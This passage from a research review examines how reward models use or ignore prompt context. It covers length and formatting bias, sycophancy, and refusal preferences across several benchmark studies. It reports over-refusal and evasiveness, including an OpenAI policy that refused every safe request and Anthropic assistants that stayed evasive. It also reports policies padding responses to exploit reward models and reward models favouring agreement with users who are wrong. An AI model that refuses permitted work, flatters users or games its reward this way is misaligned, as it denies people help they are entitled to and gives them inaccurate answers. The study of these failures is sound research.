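Suppose two prompts are equally likely to have produced a pair of responses, and let d be the average reward gap between the responses across the two prompts. If the gap is 3 with one prompt and 1 with the other, d is 2. Each prompt shifts the gap by only 1 from that average, and the same response wins both times. If the gaps are 3 and −3, d is 0 and the ranking depends entirely on the prompt.

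Prompts close to the original are therefore more informative than random ones. In a further test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared each prompt with sub-questions that ask for only part of what the original did. The original prompt gave the higher score for 69–79% of responses, depending on the model, compared with 97–99% when the alternative prompt came from a different domain. In the remaining cases, the response scored at least as high when paired with the sub-question, although it had been written for the original prompt. This is not always an error, because a full answer can also answer a narrower question well, but the same result would be expected from a reward model that doesn't penalize unrequested information.

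### Reversing the preference

The most informative test is a preference reversal between two sensible responses. In 2024, Pitis and colleagues constructed a dataset of these reversals called Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR), which includes the two essays on pineapple pizza.

They started with about 42,000 prompts from UltraFeedback that had no single correct answer. For each one, they gave GPT-4 Turbo a handful of categories, such as historical accuracy or economic feasibility. GPT-4 Turbo wrote two specific criteria from different categories and two good responses, each better on a different one. It then reviewed the results, with instructions to reject doubtful cases. For the remaining cases, it wrote two scenarios in which a user might send the prompt and want one of the responses, then reviewed those too. This left 10,167 pairs for training and 1,000 for testing. In a check of 100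 samples of each kind, people agreed with the intended answer 97% of the time for criteria and 95% for scenarios.

Each response is preferred in one of the two contexts, so a model given only the prompt should be right about half the time. The models below were not trained on RPR.

| Model | No context | With a scenario | With a criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM (13B) | 52.3% | 77.3% | 87.6% |
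| Mistral RM (7B) | 51.0% | 74.9% | 86.7% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (8B) | 49.4% | 74.5% | 85.0% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 51.6% | 81.1% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 74.8% | 90.1% |

UltraRM and Mistral RM are scalar reward models, and the others are general language models that the researchers prompted to grade responses.

A ranking that stays the same in both contexts is right in one and wrong in the other, so the share of pairs with an unchanged ranking can be at most twice the error rate. UltraRM is wrong 12.4% of the time with a criterion, so it kept the same ranking for at most about 25% of the pairs. With scenarios, the limit is about 45%. UltraRM therefore reversed its ranking for most pairs in both versions, which is evidence against the idea that reward models in general judge only the response.

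However, RPR makes this test easier in two ways. GPT-4 Turbo was instructed to write two high-quality responses, so neither should have a large advantage in general quality for the context to overcome. It was also told to avoid criteria about superficial matters such as level of detail. RPR therefore provides little evidence about length, the preference most often suspected of spreading to contexts where it doesn't belong.

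### When the context has to overcome a strong preference

Pitis and colleagues also tried contexts that conflict with general quality. They took 1,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two chatbot replies, and added a "negative" criterion. In it, they told the model that the aim was to collect bad examples and that poor responses should get higher ratings. A model that followed this criterion would agree with the users less than half the time.

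The scalar reward models hardly followed the criterion. UltraRM agreed with users on 77.1% of the comparisons without the criterion and 71.9% with it, while Mistral RM's agreement fell from 77.6% to 64.8%. Agreement for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct fell from 72.7% to 69.8%. The larger models, however, reversed most of their choices, with agreement falling to 39.3% for GPT-4 Turbo and 35.2% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct.

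A "nonsense" criterion called for meaningless responses and random ratings, so agreement with the users should have dropped to 50%, but it stayed at 71.8% for UltraRM and 66.7% for Mistral RM.

This alone is weak evidence that the scalar models ignore context. Ordinary preference data contains nothing like a request to rate bad answers highly, and a model that outputs a single fixed score cannot rate at random. The results also varied between datasets. On Preference Bench, a set of comparisons written by GPT-4, the negative criterion reduced UltraRM's agreement with the labels from 88.8% to 46.7%, a far larger change than on Chatbot Arena.

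The same model can do well on RPR and badly here even if it uses the context to the same extent in both. Suppose a context moves the reward gap by 2 points towards whichever response it favours. If the prompt-free part of the gap is 0.5, the gap is 2.5 in one context and −1.5 in the other, so the ranking reverses. If the prompt-free part is 3, the gaps are 5 and 1, so the same response ranks higher in both contexts.

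On this account, whether a reward model wrongly carries a preference into a new context depends on how strong its general preference is relative to the prompt's effect on the score. A model with no strong general preference about formality might correctly score a formal essay above a casual one when the context calls for it. If the model strongly favors long answers in general, a hint that the user is in a hurry may reduce a long answer's lead over a short one without eliminating it.

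### Four responses, four prompts

Pitis and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests more recent reward models, using four responses to each task written in different styles. It describes style by five properties: formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and how tightly the text is structured. Each property has five levels, and any two of the four styles must differ by at least eight levels in total, for example by being at opposite extremes on two properties.

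A language model then read all four responses and wrote a new prompt for each, designed to make that response the only suitable choice. For the task of defining armed robbery, the formal, terse response goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and the casual, wordy one with a request for an explanation at a community safety workshop for teenagers. Each prompt also has two paraphrases. The benchmark contains 1,097 of these sets, drawn from chat, writing, reasoning and safety tasks. For the mathematics and programming tasks, the researchers checked that the responses were correct, so that accuracy would not reveal which response suited the prompt.

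In this design, a model that ignores the prompt ranks the four responses the same way every time. Its top-ranked response is therefore the right one for 25% of prompts. In comparisons between the right response and one other, its accuracy is always 50%. Any accuracy above these levels must come from using the prompt.

Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models and set-ups. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a scalar reward model, had the highest accuracy on pairs, at 69.97%. Qwen3-235B, a much larger general language model that they asked to rank the whole list, had the highest accuracy in choosing among all four responses, at 49.27%, but the scalar model nearly matched it at 49.16%. Choosing among four is harder because the right response must win three comparisons. If these were independent, a model with 70% accuracy on each would get all three right only 34% of the time.

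Three of the reward models also appear in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's matching test, so the two abilities can be compared in the same model.

| Reward model | Own prompt beats four random prompts | Own prompt beats three related tasks | Right response of two | Right response of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 99% | 97% | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 99% | 96% | 67.3% | 45.3% |
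| Tulu-3-8B-RM | 88% | 96% | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Chance | 20% | 25% | 50% | 25% |

All three reward models almost always score a response higher with the prompt it answers than with a prompt for a related task. But when all the candidates are on topic and the prompt indicates which style would suit the user, even the best model chooses wrongly about half the time. Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning mostly require choosing among on-topic candidates, because a capable policy rarely answers a different question.

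The benchmark also compares explicit and implicit reward models. It changes the prompts, whereas Razin and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, mostly changed the wording of responses. The explicit version of Tulu-3 again does better than the implicit version trained with DPO. The implicit version was right on 55.4% of pairs and 31.1% of choices among four, not far above what a model could achieve without reading the prompt.

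Some of the lowest scores are misleading. When Zhou and Li asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to grade each response separately, it was right on only 43.8% of pairs, below chance. Their formula counts a tie as a failure, and a model that grades on a short scale is likely to produce many ties, so the low score probably reflects coarse grades more than a preference for the wrong style.

The paraphrases change the wording of the prompt but not what the user wants, so the ranking should stay the same. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B ranked all four responses in the same order for all three wordings in 58% of cases. Qwen3-235B did so in only 16% when ranking whole lists, even though its accuracy was nearly identical. Much of its sensitivity to the prompt was therefore sensitivity to wording.

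High consistency is not good in itself, because a model that didn't use the prompt at all would score 100%. The measure is also strict, since one swap between two nearly equal responses counts as a change. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's data, paraphrasing the prompt moved the Skywork model's scores by 0.18 standard deviations on average, compared with 3.16 for substituting a random wrong prompt. Shifts as small as those from paraphrasing would rarely change the ranking unless two responses already had similar scores.

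### Stated and unstated cues

In both benchmarks, the reward model gets a fairly direct description of what the user wants, which real users often don't give. The difference between criteria and scenarios in RPR gives some idea of how much this matters. A criterion names the quality that decides which response is better, while a scenario requires the model to infer it. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points lower with scenarios than with criteria for the models in the table above, but people's agreement was only 2 points lower in the small human check. The scenarios were clear enough for people, so the models must have had trouble inferring the deciding quality.

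The scenarios are not very subtle. The one about the business competition mentions that the student wants to highlight the economic benefits of pineapple on pizza, which practically repeats the criterion. A real student might ask only for a five-paragraph essay. The prompt would then leave out the fact that decides which essay is better, and no reward model could recover it.

System prompts are closer to what a deployed model receives. Pitis and colleagues tested them with Multifaceted Bench, a dataset with several system prompts for each user prompt and a response written for each system prompt. Given the system prompt, UltraRM chose the matching response 65.5% of the time and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct 68.7%, both up from about 50% without it. These figures are well below those for RPR scenarios, but some of the Multifaceted Bench labels may be debatable because the responses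 weren't designed to be compared with each other.

In RMGAP, the cues are explicit for a different reason. The language model that wrote each prompt was given all four responses, so it could describe exactly what set one apart. Users write real prompts before the responses exist, and rarely mention style in them. Nearly everyone would understand that "What is the boiling point of water?" calls for a short answer, even though the question doesn't mention length.

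A reward model that misses a stated preference may often miss an unstated one too, but it need not. The scores on these benchmarks therefore aren't necessarily upper limits on how well a model handles unstated preferences. RMGAP requires a model to weigh unusual combinations of five stylistic properties. The link between simple factual questions and short answers is far more common and appears many times in pretraining data. A reward model could fail to tell a terse, formal definition from a detailed, formal one and still score a one-line answer higher when the question is about boiling water.

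The scores could also be too high or too low as estimates for real users. They could be too high because language models wrote the responses and most of the prompts, and the cues in such text may be unusually easy for a reward model built on a similar language model to detect. Zhou and Li accept that the ranking of models could change with prompts and responses written by people. The scores could be too low because some prompts may have no clear best response. Zhou and Li inspected a fifth of the sets by hand, but their main results include no human score, and if people would also disagree about which of four styles suits a given prompt, 49% is less of a failure than it appears.

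Modrzejewski and Radzikowski provide some evidence from conversations without planted cues. For 163 multi-turn HelpSteer2 prompts, they scored the final response once with the full conversation and once with only the user's last message. Across 17 reward models and language-model judges, the score moved by 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations on average, several times the effect of a paraphrase, so the models clearly use earlier turns. But they measured individual scores, and two responses' scores could rise or fall together without changing the ranking.

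## How far do preferences for length and formatting spread?

Most studies of these preferences report that, averaged over a set of prompts, a reward model picks the longer or more heavily formatted response too often. Spurious transfer is a narrower claim, because it requires the preference to be right in its original context and wrong in the new one.

To measure how far a preference for length spreads, a study needs separate results for each type of prompt and independent evidence about which answers are better for that type. Suppose a test set has 80 requests for explanations and 20 for quick facts. One reward model picks the long answer for every explanation and the short answer for every fact. Another picks the long answer 80% of the time for both types. Both favour long answers 80% of the time overall, but if short answers are better for quick facts, only the second model has extended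 the preference too far.

### Length in early open reward models

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets: WebGPT (human judgments of long answers to general questions), Stack (votes on answers to technical questions) and RLCD (conversations with automatically generated labels). They then trained policies with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. On WebGPT, the average response grew from 100 tokens to 230.

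To see how much of the rise in reward came from length, "A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF" sorted responses from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and measured the gain inside each bin. The gains within bins made up 2% of the total rise for WebGPT, 27% for RLCD and 53% for Stack. The rest came from longer responses. Stack's share may be high partly because its responses were already close to the length limit.

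They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Simulated annotators preferred the resulting WebGPT policy to the original one 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. For RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%. The annotators were language models and may have favoured length themselves, but length alone was not enough, since picking the longest of eight responses from the original policy won only 48% of the time on WebGPT.

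Although longer responses won only slightly more than half of the training pairs, the correlation between length and reward among eight responses to the same prompt averaged 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. Balancing the data so that longer responses won no more often than shorter ones reduced the correlation to around zero for WebGPT and Stack, but accuracy also fell by 8 to 9 points. For RLCD the correlation stayed at 0.62, so the imbalance can't fully explain it.

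This is strong evidence that early reward models relied on length, but not that the preference spread to other kinds of task, because each model was tested only on the kind of task it was trained on.

### What people prefer when accuracy is equal

One objection is that people really do like longer answers. The best evidence for this comes from *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* by Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), who analysed about 128,000 votes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). They had a language model score the accuracy of every response, then used a statistical model to separate the effects of accuracy, length, formatting and which model had written the response. With everything else equal, a response one standard deviation longer won 60% of the time. Only 9% of users preferred shorter responses.

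The preference also depended on the prompt. The researchers computed three scores from each prompt's text. For prompts one standard deviation above average on one of these scores, the longer response's win rate rose to 66%. Their formula is linear, so it implies a win rate of about 53% at one standard deviation below average, and a preference for shorter responses starting at around one and a half standard deviations below. A fixed bonus for length would therefore match the average Arena user's preference fairly well on most prompts but not on a minority of them.

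Increasing the number of list items, headers or bold phrases by one standard deviation changed the average win rate by less than two percentage points. A response with a table won 54% of the time, but 42% of Arena users preferred the version without one. A reward model that almost always favours formatted text therefore can't be reflecting a preference that Arena users share.

These estimates come from responses that differed in many ways at once. A longer response may include a useful example that the accuracy score doesn't measure. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that some of the correlation between reward and length can't be removed because it reflects how informative the responses are. To separate a feature from the quality that tends to accompany it, researchers have to change the feature while keeping the content the same.

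### Rewriting a response to change one feature

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected responses that contained a formatting pattern, such as bold text or a list, and removed the pattern to get a second version with the same content. They made 200 pairs for each pattern and recorded how often each model preferred the formatted version, counting each tie as half a win.

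| Model | Prefers bold | Prefers list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge | 89.5% | 75.8% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 99.3% | 88.8% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.0% | 50.5% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5% | 68.5% |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 84.0% |
| Zephyr-Beta-Mistral-7B (implicit) | 37.5% | 50.0% |

Zhang and colleagues expect an unbiased model to score about 50%, which is too strict as a general rule, since cooking instructions are easier to follow as numbered steps. But a score of 98% for bold text would be correct only if bold improved practically every answer. The table also shows that the models don't have a single preference for formatting in general. ArmoRM nearly always favoured bold but showed no preference for or against lists. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX trained further on data meant to reduce other biases, had a weaker preference for bold than FsfairX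 but a stronger one for lists.

Some of the preference for formatting comes from the labels. In human votes from Chatbot Arena, 39% of the preferred responses contained a list, compared with 32% of the others. The skew was larger for bold text in comparisons that GPT-4 judged for the AlpacaEval benchmark, where 43% of the preferred responses contained it, compared with 17% of the others. These counts don't control for content, so better responses may have had more formatting.

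A language model asked to add a list to a response may also tidy the grammar, and the reward model may respond to that. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They have a language model rewrite the original response to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compare these two rewrites with each other, so both carry the rewriter's habits.

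The researchers tested five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?", the jargon version of the response replaces "healthy blood pressure" with "hemodynamic homeostasis". They used 100 prompts for each feature, and three people judged each pair of responses. For each model, they measured *skew*, which is how often the model prefers the version with more of the feature, and *miscalibration*, which is how often its choice differs from the majority of the three people.

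Four reward models trained on the open Skywork preference dataset preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. Across all features and models, including three commercial language models used as judges, skew was above 60% and miscalibration averaged 39.4%. The reward models' miscalibration exceeded 50% on jargon and vagueness. Participants could declare a tie, which the formula counts as a choice against the version with the feature, so some of the disagreement may come from pairs that people found equally good.

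Structure looks like the exception, with a miscalibration of only about 15%, because people preferred the structured version about as often as the reward models did. However, this doesn't show that the models distinguish suitable lists from unsuitable ones. If people chose the list in roughly nine pairs out of ten, a model that always chose it would disagree with them only about 10% of the time, less often than the actual reward models did. Testing for that ability would require results from the few pairs where people preferred prose, which the study doesn't report separately.

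This human result is also hard to reconcile with the Arena estimates, in which lists had little effect. The experiment probably made structure more noticeable, because it used short, single-sentence questions and showed people two versions that differed in little else. Arena prompts are far more varied.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how well the amount of a feature predicted which response was chosen. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. When the features appeared on their own, people tended slightly to choose responses with less of them, while the reward model tended to choose responses with more.

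The results for jargon suggest how this can happen. In a sample of the training data, when only one of two responses contained jargon, annotators chose that response 54.4% of the time. Technical terms in real responses often come with expertise, but the rewrites added only the terms. People favoured the terms less in the rewrites, while the reward models still favoured them. The models applied a preference where its justification was missing, but the change was in the rest of the response rather than in the prompt. Bharadwaj and colleagues don't compare types of prompt, so their study shows that reward models misjudge these features, but not that a preference spread from one context to another.

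### Implanting a preference with a few hundred pairs

Zhang and colleagues also created a format preference from scratch. They started from a filtered version of UltraFeedback with at most 71,600 pairs and deleted every pair that contained the pattern they were studying. Then they added a small number of pairs in which the same response appeared with and without the pattern, always marking the formatted version as chosen. They trained a reward model from Llama 3 8B on each mixture.

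| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Prefers bold | Prefers list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Adding at most about 100 list pairs (0.14%) was enough to turn indifference to lists into a clear preference. Doubling the list pairs from 0.70% to 1.40% raised the figure only from 77.5% to 79.5%.

The experiment's design explains much of this efficiency. The two responses in each added pair differ only in format, so format is all the reward model can learn from them. The researchers had deleted every other example of the pattern, so nothing in the data contradicted the rule that lists are better. In a real dataset, lists sometimes lose, which would slow the learning. The test pairs were also built the same way as the added ones. The experiment therefore shows that a reward model readily learns a context-free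 rule when the data contain no counterexamples. It doesn't show whether a preference for lists in recipes would spread to condolence letters, because the added pairs didn't limit the preference to one kind of prompt.

Policies trained on the biased reward models also picked up the implanted preferences, using more bold text and lists. The effect was larger when the reward model kept scoring fresh responses during training than when it labelled a fixed set once. Removing every pair with bold text or lists was a poor remedy because it discarded 57% of the data, and accuracy on the harder chat comparisons in RewardBench fell from 71.4% to 64.4%.

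### Results by type of prompt

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to the required breakdown. It covers chat, code, math and safety, and each prompt has a right answer and a wrong one. In chat, for instance, the wrong answer contains a planted factual error. GPT-4o produced three versions of each answer: a concise one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting such as headers and bold. Every version of the right answer is compared with every version of the wrong one, which gives nine comparisons per prompt.

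The reward model with the best overall score in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, was right 74.7% of the time when both answers had the same style. When the wrong answer had the richer style, its accuracy fell to 46.6% overall, 28.4% in math and 30.7% in code.

Wang and colleagues published a fuller breakdown in 2026 for a reward model they trained from Gemma 2 9B on the Skywork data. They split the safety prompts into harmful requests, where the right answer is a refusal, and harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the odds of a correct choice when style favours the right answer divided by the odds when style favours the wrong one.

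| Type of prompt | Richer style on right answer | Same style | Richer style on wrong answer | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5% | 73.2% | 29.9% | 22 |
| Code | 73.0% | 52.2% | 29.1% | 7 |
| Math | 88.7% | 60.6% | 21.4% | 29 |
| Safety, should refuse | 99.1% | 98.6% | 96.9% | 4 |
| Safety, should answer | 96.3% | 92.2% | 74.9% | 9 |

In chat, code and math, the reward model ranked most pairs wrongly when the wrong answer had the richer style. Style also affected rankings for harmful requests, more than is apparent from the percentages. The odds of a correct ranking fell from about 110 to 1 to about 31 to 1. The reward model still ranked nearly all of these pairs correctly, mainly because refusals differ so much from harmful answers. A bonus for style can be present for every type of prompt but change the ranking only where the reward model does not clearly separate right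 answers from wrong ones.

The math result is more striking because the detailed and concise answers differ much less in relative length than they do in chat. In chat, the detailed version of a right answer averages 351 tokens, nearly nine times the concise version's 40. In math, the averages are 500 and 319. Even so, the change in length and formatting affected the odds at least as much in math as in chat.

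These results show that the preference for length is wrong in math, where a long, wrong solution should never beat a short, correct one. Spurious transfer also requires that the preference spread to math from another context, such as chat, and that is uncertain. Wang and colleagues describe surface cues as real predictors of the chosen response in the training data, but they don't report whether this held for math prompts or only for chat. If longer solutions also won most of the math pairs, the reward model may have learned the mistake from math data, with no transfer from chat. Training on chat pairs alone and testing on math would distinguish the two explanations.

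There is some evidence that a preference for length can stay within one kind of task. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared policies trained against a reward model on different mixtures of prompts. Answers to the open-ended questions in AlpacaEval averaged 400 tokens after training on math prompts and 729 after training on chat prompts. On MATH500, a set of math problems, every trained policy averaged between 433 and 557 tokens, close to the starting model's 466. Even the policy trained on math prompts did not become much wordier on math. These results describe the policies rather than the reward model, though, and a policy may keep its math answers short because there are few ways to pad them.

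### Newer reward models can penalize length

Reward models have changed since 2023, partly because developers now curate their data to reduce length bias. *PIKA* (2025) examined 5,000 prompts with five candidate responses each. The responses a reward model chose were on average only 7.5% longer than those it rejected, and it chose the longest candidate for 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% by chance. These averages suggest that the overall bias is modest, but they could hide opposite errors on different prompts.

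Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found errors in both directions. They tested an older reward model built on DeBERTa (a small language model from before the chatbot era) and four recent ones, including some of the highest scorers on RewardBench 2. For each of a set of grade-school math problems, they produced a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words, and a version of the correct answer padded to about 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded.

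Padding the correct answer affected the choices of all five reward models. DeBERTa was at chance with the ordinary answers but usually chose the correct one once it was padded, so its accuracy rose because it preferred longer answers. Several of the recent models more often preferred the wrong answer when the correct one was padded, which Fein and colleagues attribute to overcorrection in the training data.

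Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has been cited as an example of a model overcorrected for length, but it still tended to score longer responses higher on the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, with a rank correlation of 0.27 between length and score. It may penalize length in math and reward it elsewhere. But the RewardBench 2 correlation doesn't control for quality, so the longer responses may have been better.

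### Corrections that ignore the context

Fein and colleagues divide biases by whether a simple correction can remove them. For length, they take the reward model's internal states for padded and concise versions of correct answers, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction *p* that represents verbosity. They then remove that direction from the internal state *h* of every response before the model calculates its score:

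h_new = h − (p · h) p.

If the state were (3, 4) and the verbosity direction (1, 0), the corrected state would be (0, 4). No retraining is necessary.

The correction worked well for length. On responses to AlpacaEval prompts, the average magnitude of the within-prompt correlation between length and reward fell from 0.10 to 0.04. On new math problems it fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and best-of-64 accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 dropped by less than a point.

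The correction also reduced a bias towards confident answers. Before it, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%, and all five preferred a wrong answer without a hedge to the same answer with one. Afterwards, each model preferred the direct wording on questions where it could identify the right answer and the hedged wording where it couldn't. A uniform bonus for confidence seems to have masked a more sensible preference that depended on context.

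The same treatment did not work on sycophancy. To measure this, the researchers added a suggested answer to the user's question and counted how often the reward model ranked that answer highest. They used only questions that the model got right without a suggestion, so the suggestion would explain any switch to a wrong answer.

| Reward model | Follows a correct suggestion | Follows a wrong suggestion |
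|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 60% | 63% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 84% | 43% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 96% | 24% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 89% | 31% |
| AllenAI-Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 58% |

This test comes closer to the standard for spurious transfer than any of the tests on length or formatting, because agreement is correct only when the user is, and the results are reported separately for users who are right and users who are wrong. The recent models do distinguish between the two cases, but they still extend agreement to between 24% and 58% of the cases where it is a mistake. Removing a direction for agreement reduced mistaken agreement, but it also reduced justified agreement or made something else worse. A fixed direction can't represent a rule that favors agreement when the user is correct and disfavors it otherwise.

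Length can cause the same difficulty when the prompts are varied enough. Wang and colleagues tried to remove style bias by reweighting the training pairs to raise accuracy where style had favoured the wrong answer, then retraining their reward model. That accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9% in chat but hardly changed in code. The largest side effect was on harmless prompts that sound alarming, where accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% when the helpful answer had a richer style than the refusal. For these prompts, the better response is usually longer because the alternative is a brief refusal.

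## What happens to preferences about refusing?

Whether a response should refuse depends almost entirely on the request. A good response to "How do I kill a Python process?" explains how to close the program, but a request for help with killing a person calls for a refusal. If a reward model learns from harmful requests that refusals are better and applies this to the Python question, it will favour a useless response. Policies trained on such scores tend towards *over-refusal*, which means refusing safe requests, often because they resemble unsafe ones. Conversely, a preference for full answers can spread to requests that call for a refusal.

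### Evasive answers in Anthropic's early assistants

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) give an early account in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They collected two separate sets of preference pairs at Anthropic. For the helpfulness set, crowdworkers asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness set, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful responses (*red teaming*) and chose the more harmful one. The researchers then treated the other response as the better one in training.

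The researchers trained reward models on sets of 42,000 comparisons, varying the mixture from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. Models trained on only one kind of data scored far below chance on the other kind. A model that had learned nothing relevant to the other kind would score about 50%, so the lower scores mean that the models applied a learned preference that was usually wrong in the new context. This spurious transfer happened in both directions.

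Reward models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data did well on both. Bai and colleagues suggest that these models may first classify the conversation and then score the response accordingly, which would be a rule that depends on context. Larger models handled the mixture better. When they gave the harmlessness data ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion.

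A reward model that learns a conditional rule can still learn the wrong condition. Besides differing in danger, the two datasets contained different kinds of messages, since red-teamers write provocations and other workers ask for help with essays and plans. The model could learn to tell the datasets apart without learning what makes a request dangerous, and then treat a gloomy but harmless message as if it came from a red-teamer. This would fit the behaviour of the early policies, which gave the same exaggerated responses to all remotely sensitive questions, for example recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

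Bai and colleagues instead suggest that the policy optimized harmlessness too much and helpfulness too little. A policy can get a very good harmlessness score by replying "I can't answer that" to harmful requests, which is easier to learn than being helpful. The data also contained few refusals that explained the problem or tried to talk the user out of it, because workers chose the worse response at every turn and the conversations deteriorated. On this account, the reward model could rank most pairs correctly and still produce an evasive policy. The researchers partly fixed the evasiveness by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning.

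A second Anthropic paper, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), attributes more of the problem to the annotations, reporting that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive responses to harmful inputs. It also reports that once the assistant met an objectionable request, it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. Because the behaviour depended on earlier turns, it looks less like a context-free preference for evasion than a conditional rule with too broad a condition: be evasive if anything objectionable has come up. Red-team conversations could easily teach such a rule, because a worker who has made one harmful request will probably make another.

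The same paper shows that the annotators' instructions mattered. The earlier instructions did not distinguish a flat refusal from a thoughtful one. In new comparison tests, the researchers told workers to prefer the more thoughtful and transparent response when both were similarly harmless. In these tests, the harmlessness ratings of the assistant trained on the older human labels declined late in training. The researchers suspect that it was becoming more evasive, which the old instructions would have rewarded and the new ones penalized.

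For their new assistant, they replaced the human harmlessness labels with about 183,000 comparisons made by a language model, which applied written principles such as choosing what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. The assistant was almost never evasive. However, when they trained it for too long, it became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its responses to red-team prompts.

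### How too few bad refusals led a policy to refuse everything

OpenAI encountered a more extreme version of the problem. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) used a policy that assigned every request one of three types of response. A *hard refusal*, for requests such as advice on committing a crime, is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A *soft refusal*, for users who express a wish to harm themselves, acknowledges their emotional state and declines to provide methods. The third type, compliance, is for ordinary requests and for safe ones close to the boundary, such as classifying a hateful text or writing a story in which a character dies by suicide.

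Experienced annotators rated four responses to each prompt from 1 to 7 under detailed guidelines. OpenAI added these ratings to its ordinary preference data, trained a reward model on the combined data, and used that model to train a policy. The policy refused every safe prompt in the evaluation set and got a perfect score for safety.

Mu and colleagues traced this to the mix of examples. The data had about as many requests that should be refused as requests that should be answered. The former came with high-ranked refusals, but only a third of the latter came with a low-ranked refusal, so good refusals outnumbered bad ones by three to one. If each example is treated as one comparison, a rule that favours refusals whatever the prompt would be right 75% of the time. With equal numbers of good and bad refusals, it would be right 50% of the time, and the reward model would have to use the prompt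 to do better.

The safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data. The other 99% had no unsafe requests and probably few refusals, so it would have given the model little evidence against the idea that refusals are good. Zhang and colleagues implanted a preference for lists under similar conditions.

On safe prompts, the faulty reward model gave refusals and good answers almost the same average score. That was enough to cause over-refusal, because the policy lost almost no reward by refusing safe requests and gained a lot by refusing dangerous ones, and refusing everything is much easier than telling the two apart.

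To repair the data, the researchers took every request that should be answered and replaced one of its poorer responses with a refusal from a list of about 50. The new policy no longer refused everything, but it was still too cautious. They compared it with a policy trained without safety data and with one trained with their alternative, *rule-based rewards*. Team members judged the responses without knowing which policy had produced them.

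| Training data or reward | Responses without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With corrected human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Rule-based rewards add a second term to the reward model's score:

total reward = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is a number describing the response, such as the probability that it apologizes, refuses, or criticizes the user. A language model estimates these probabilities by answering yes-or-no questions. The weights w come from training on synthetic responses ranked according to the rules, which pushes each better response to score at least one point higher than each worse one. The rules depend on the type of request, so a refusal counts in a response's favour for a dangerous request and against it for a safe one.

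The context dependence is therefore part of the design, so the reward model doesn't have to infer it from pairs. But the method still has to classify each request correctly. Human labels agreed with the automatic labels only 85% of the time on prompts automatically marked as ones to answer, and 90% of the time on hard refusals.

The rules also cover how a model refuses, for example by penalizing judgmental language. Such language persists. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) analysed 3,200 request-response pairs and found that most models justify refusals on ethical grounds in a way that shifts the blame onto the user.

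Mu and colleagues also describe a preference that depended on a hidden context, the user's location, which was missing from the data. When ranking responses to requests about self-harm, some annotators favoured those that gave the phone number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other regions. A reward model trained on these rankings could learn to reward the US number for everyone. The paper reports only what the annotators preferred, not whether a reward model learned the same preference.

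### A general rule with memorized exceptions

The Anthropic and OpenAI results both involve too much refusing. Verhoeven and colleagues found the opposite tendency in a study designed to separate what reward models memorize from what they generalize.

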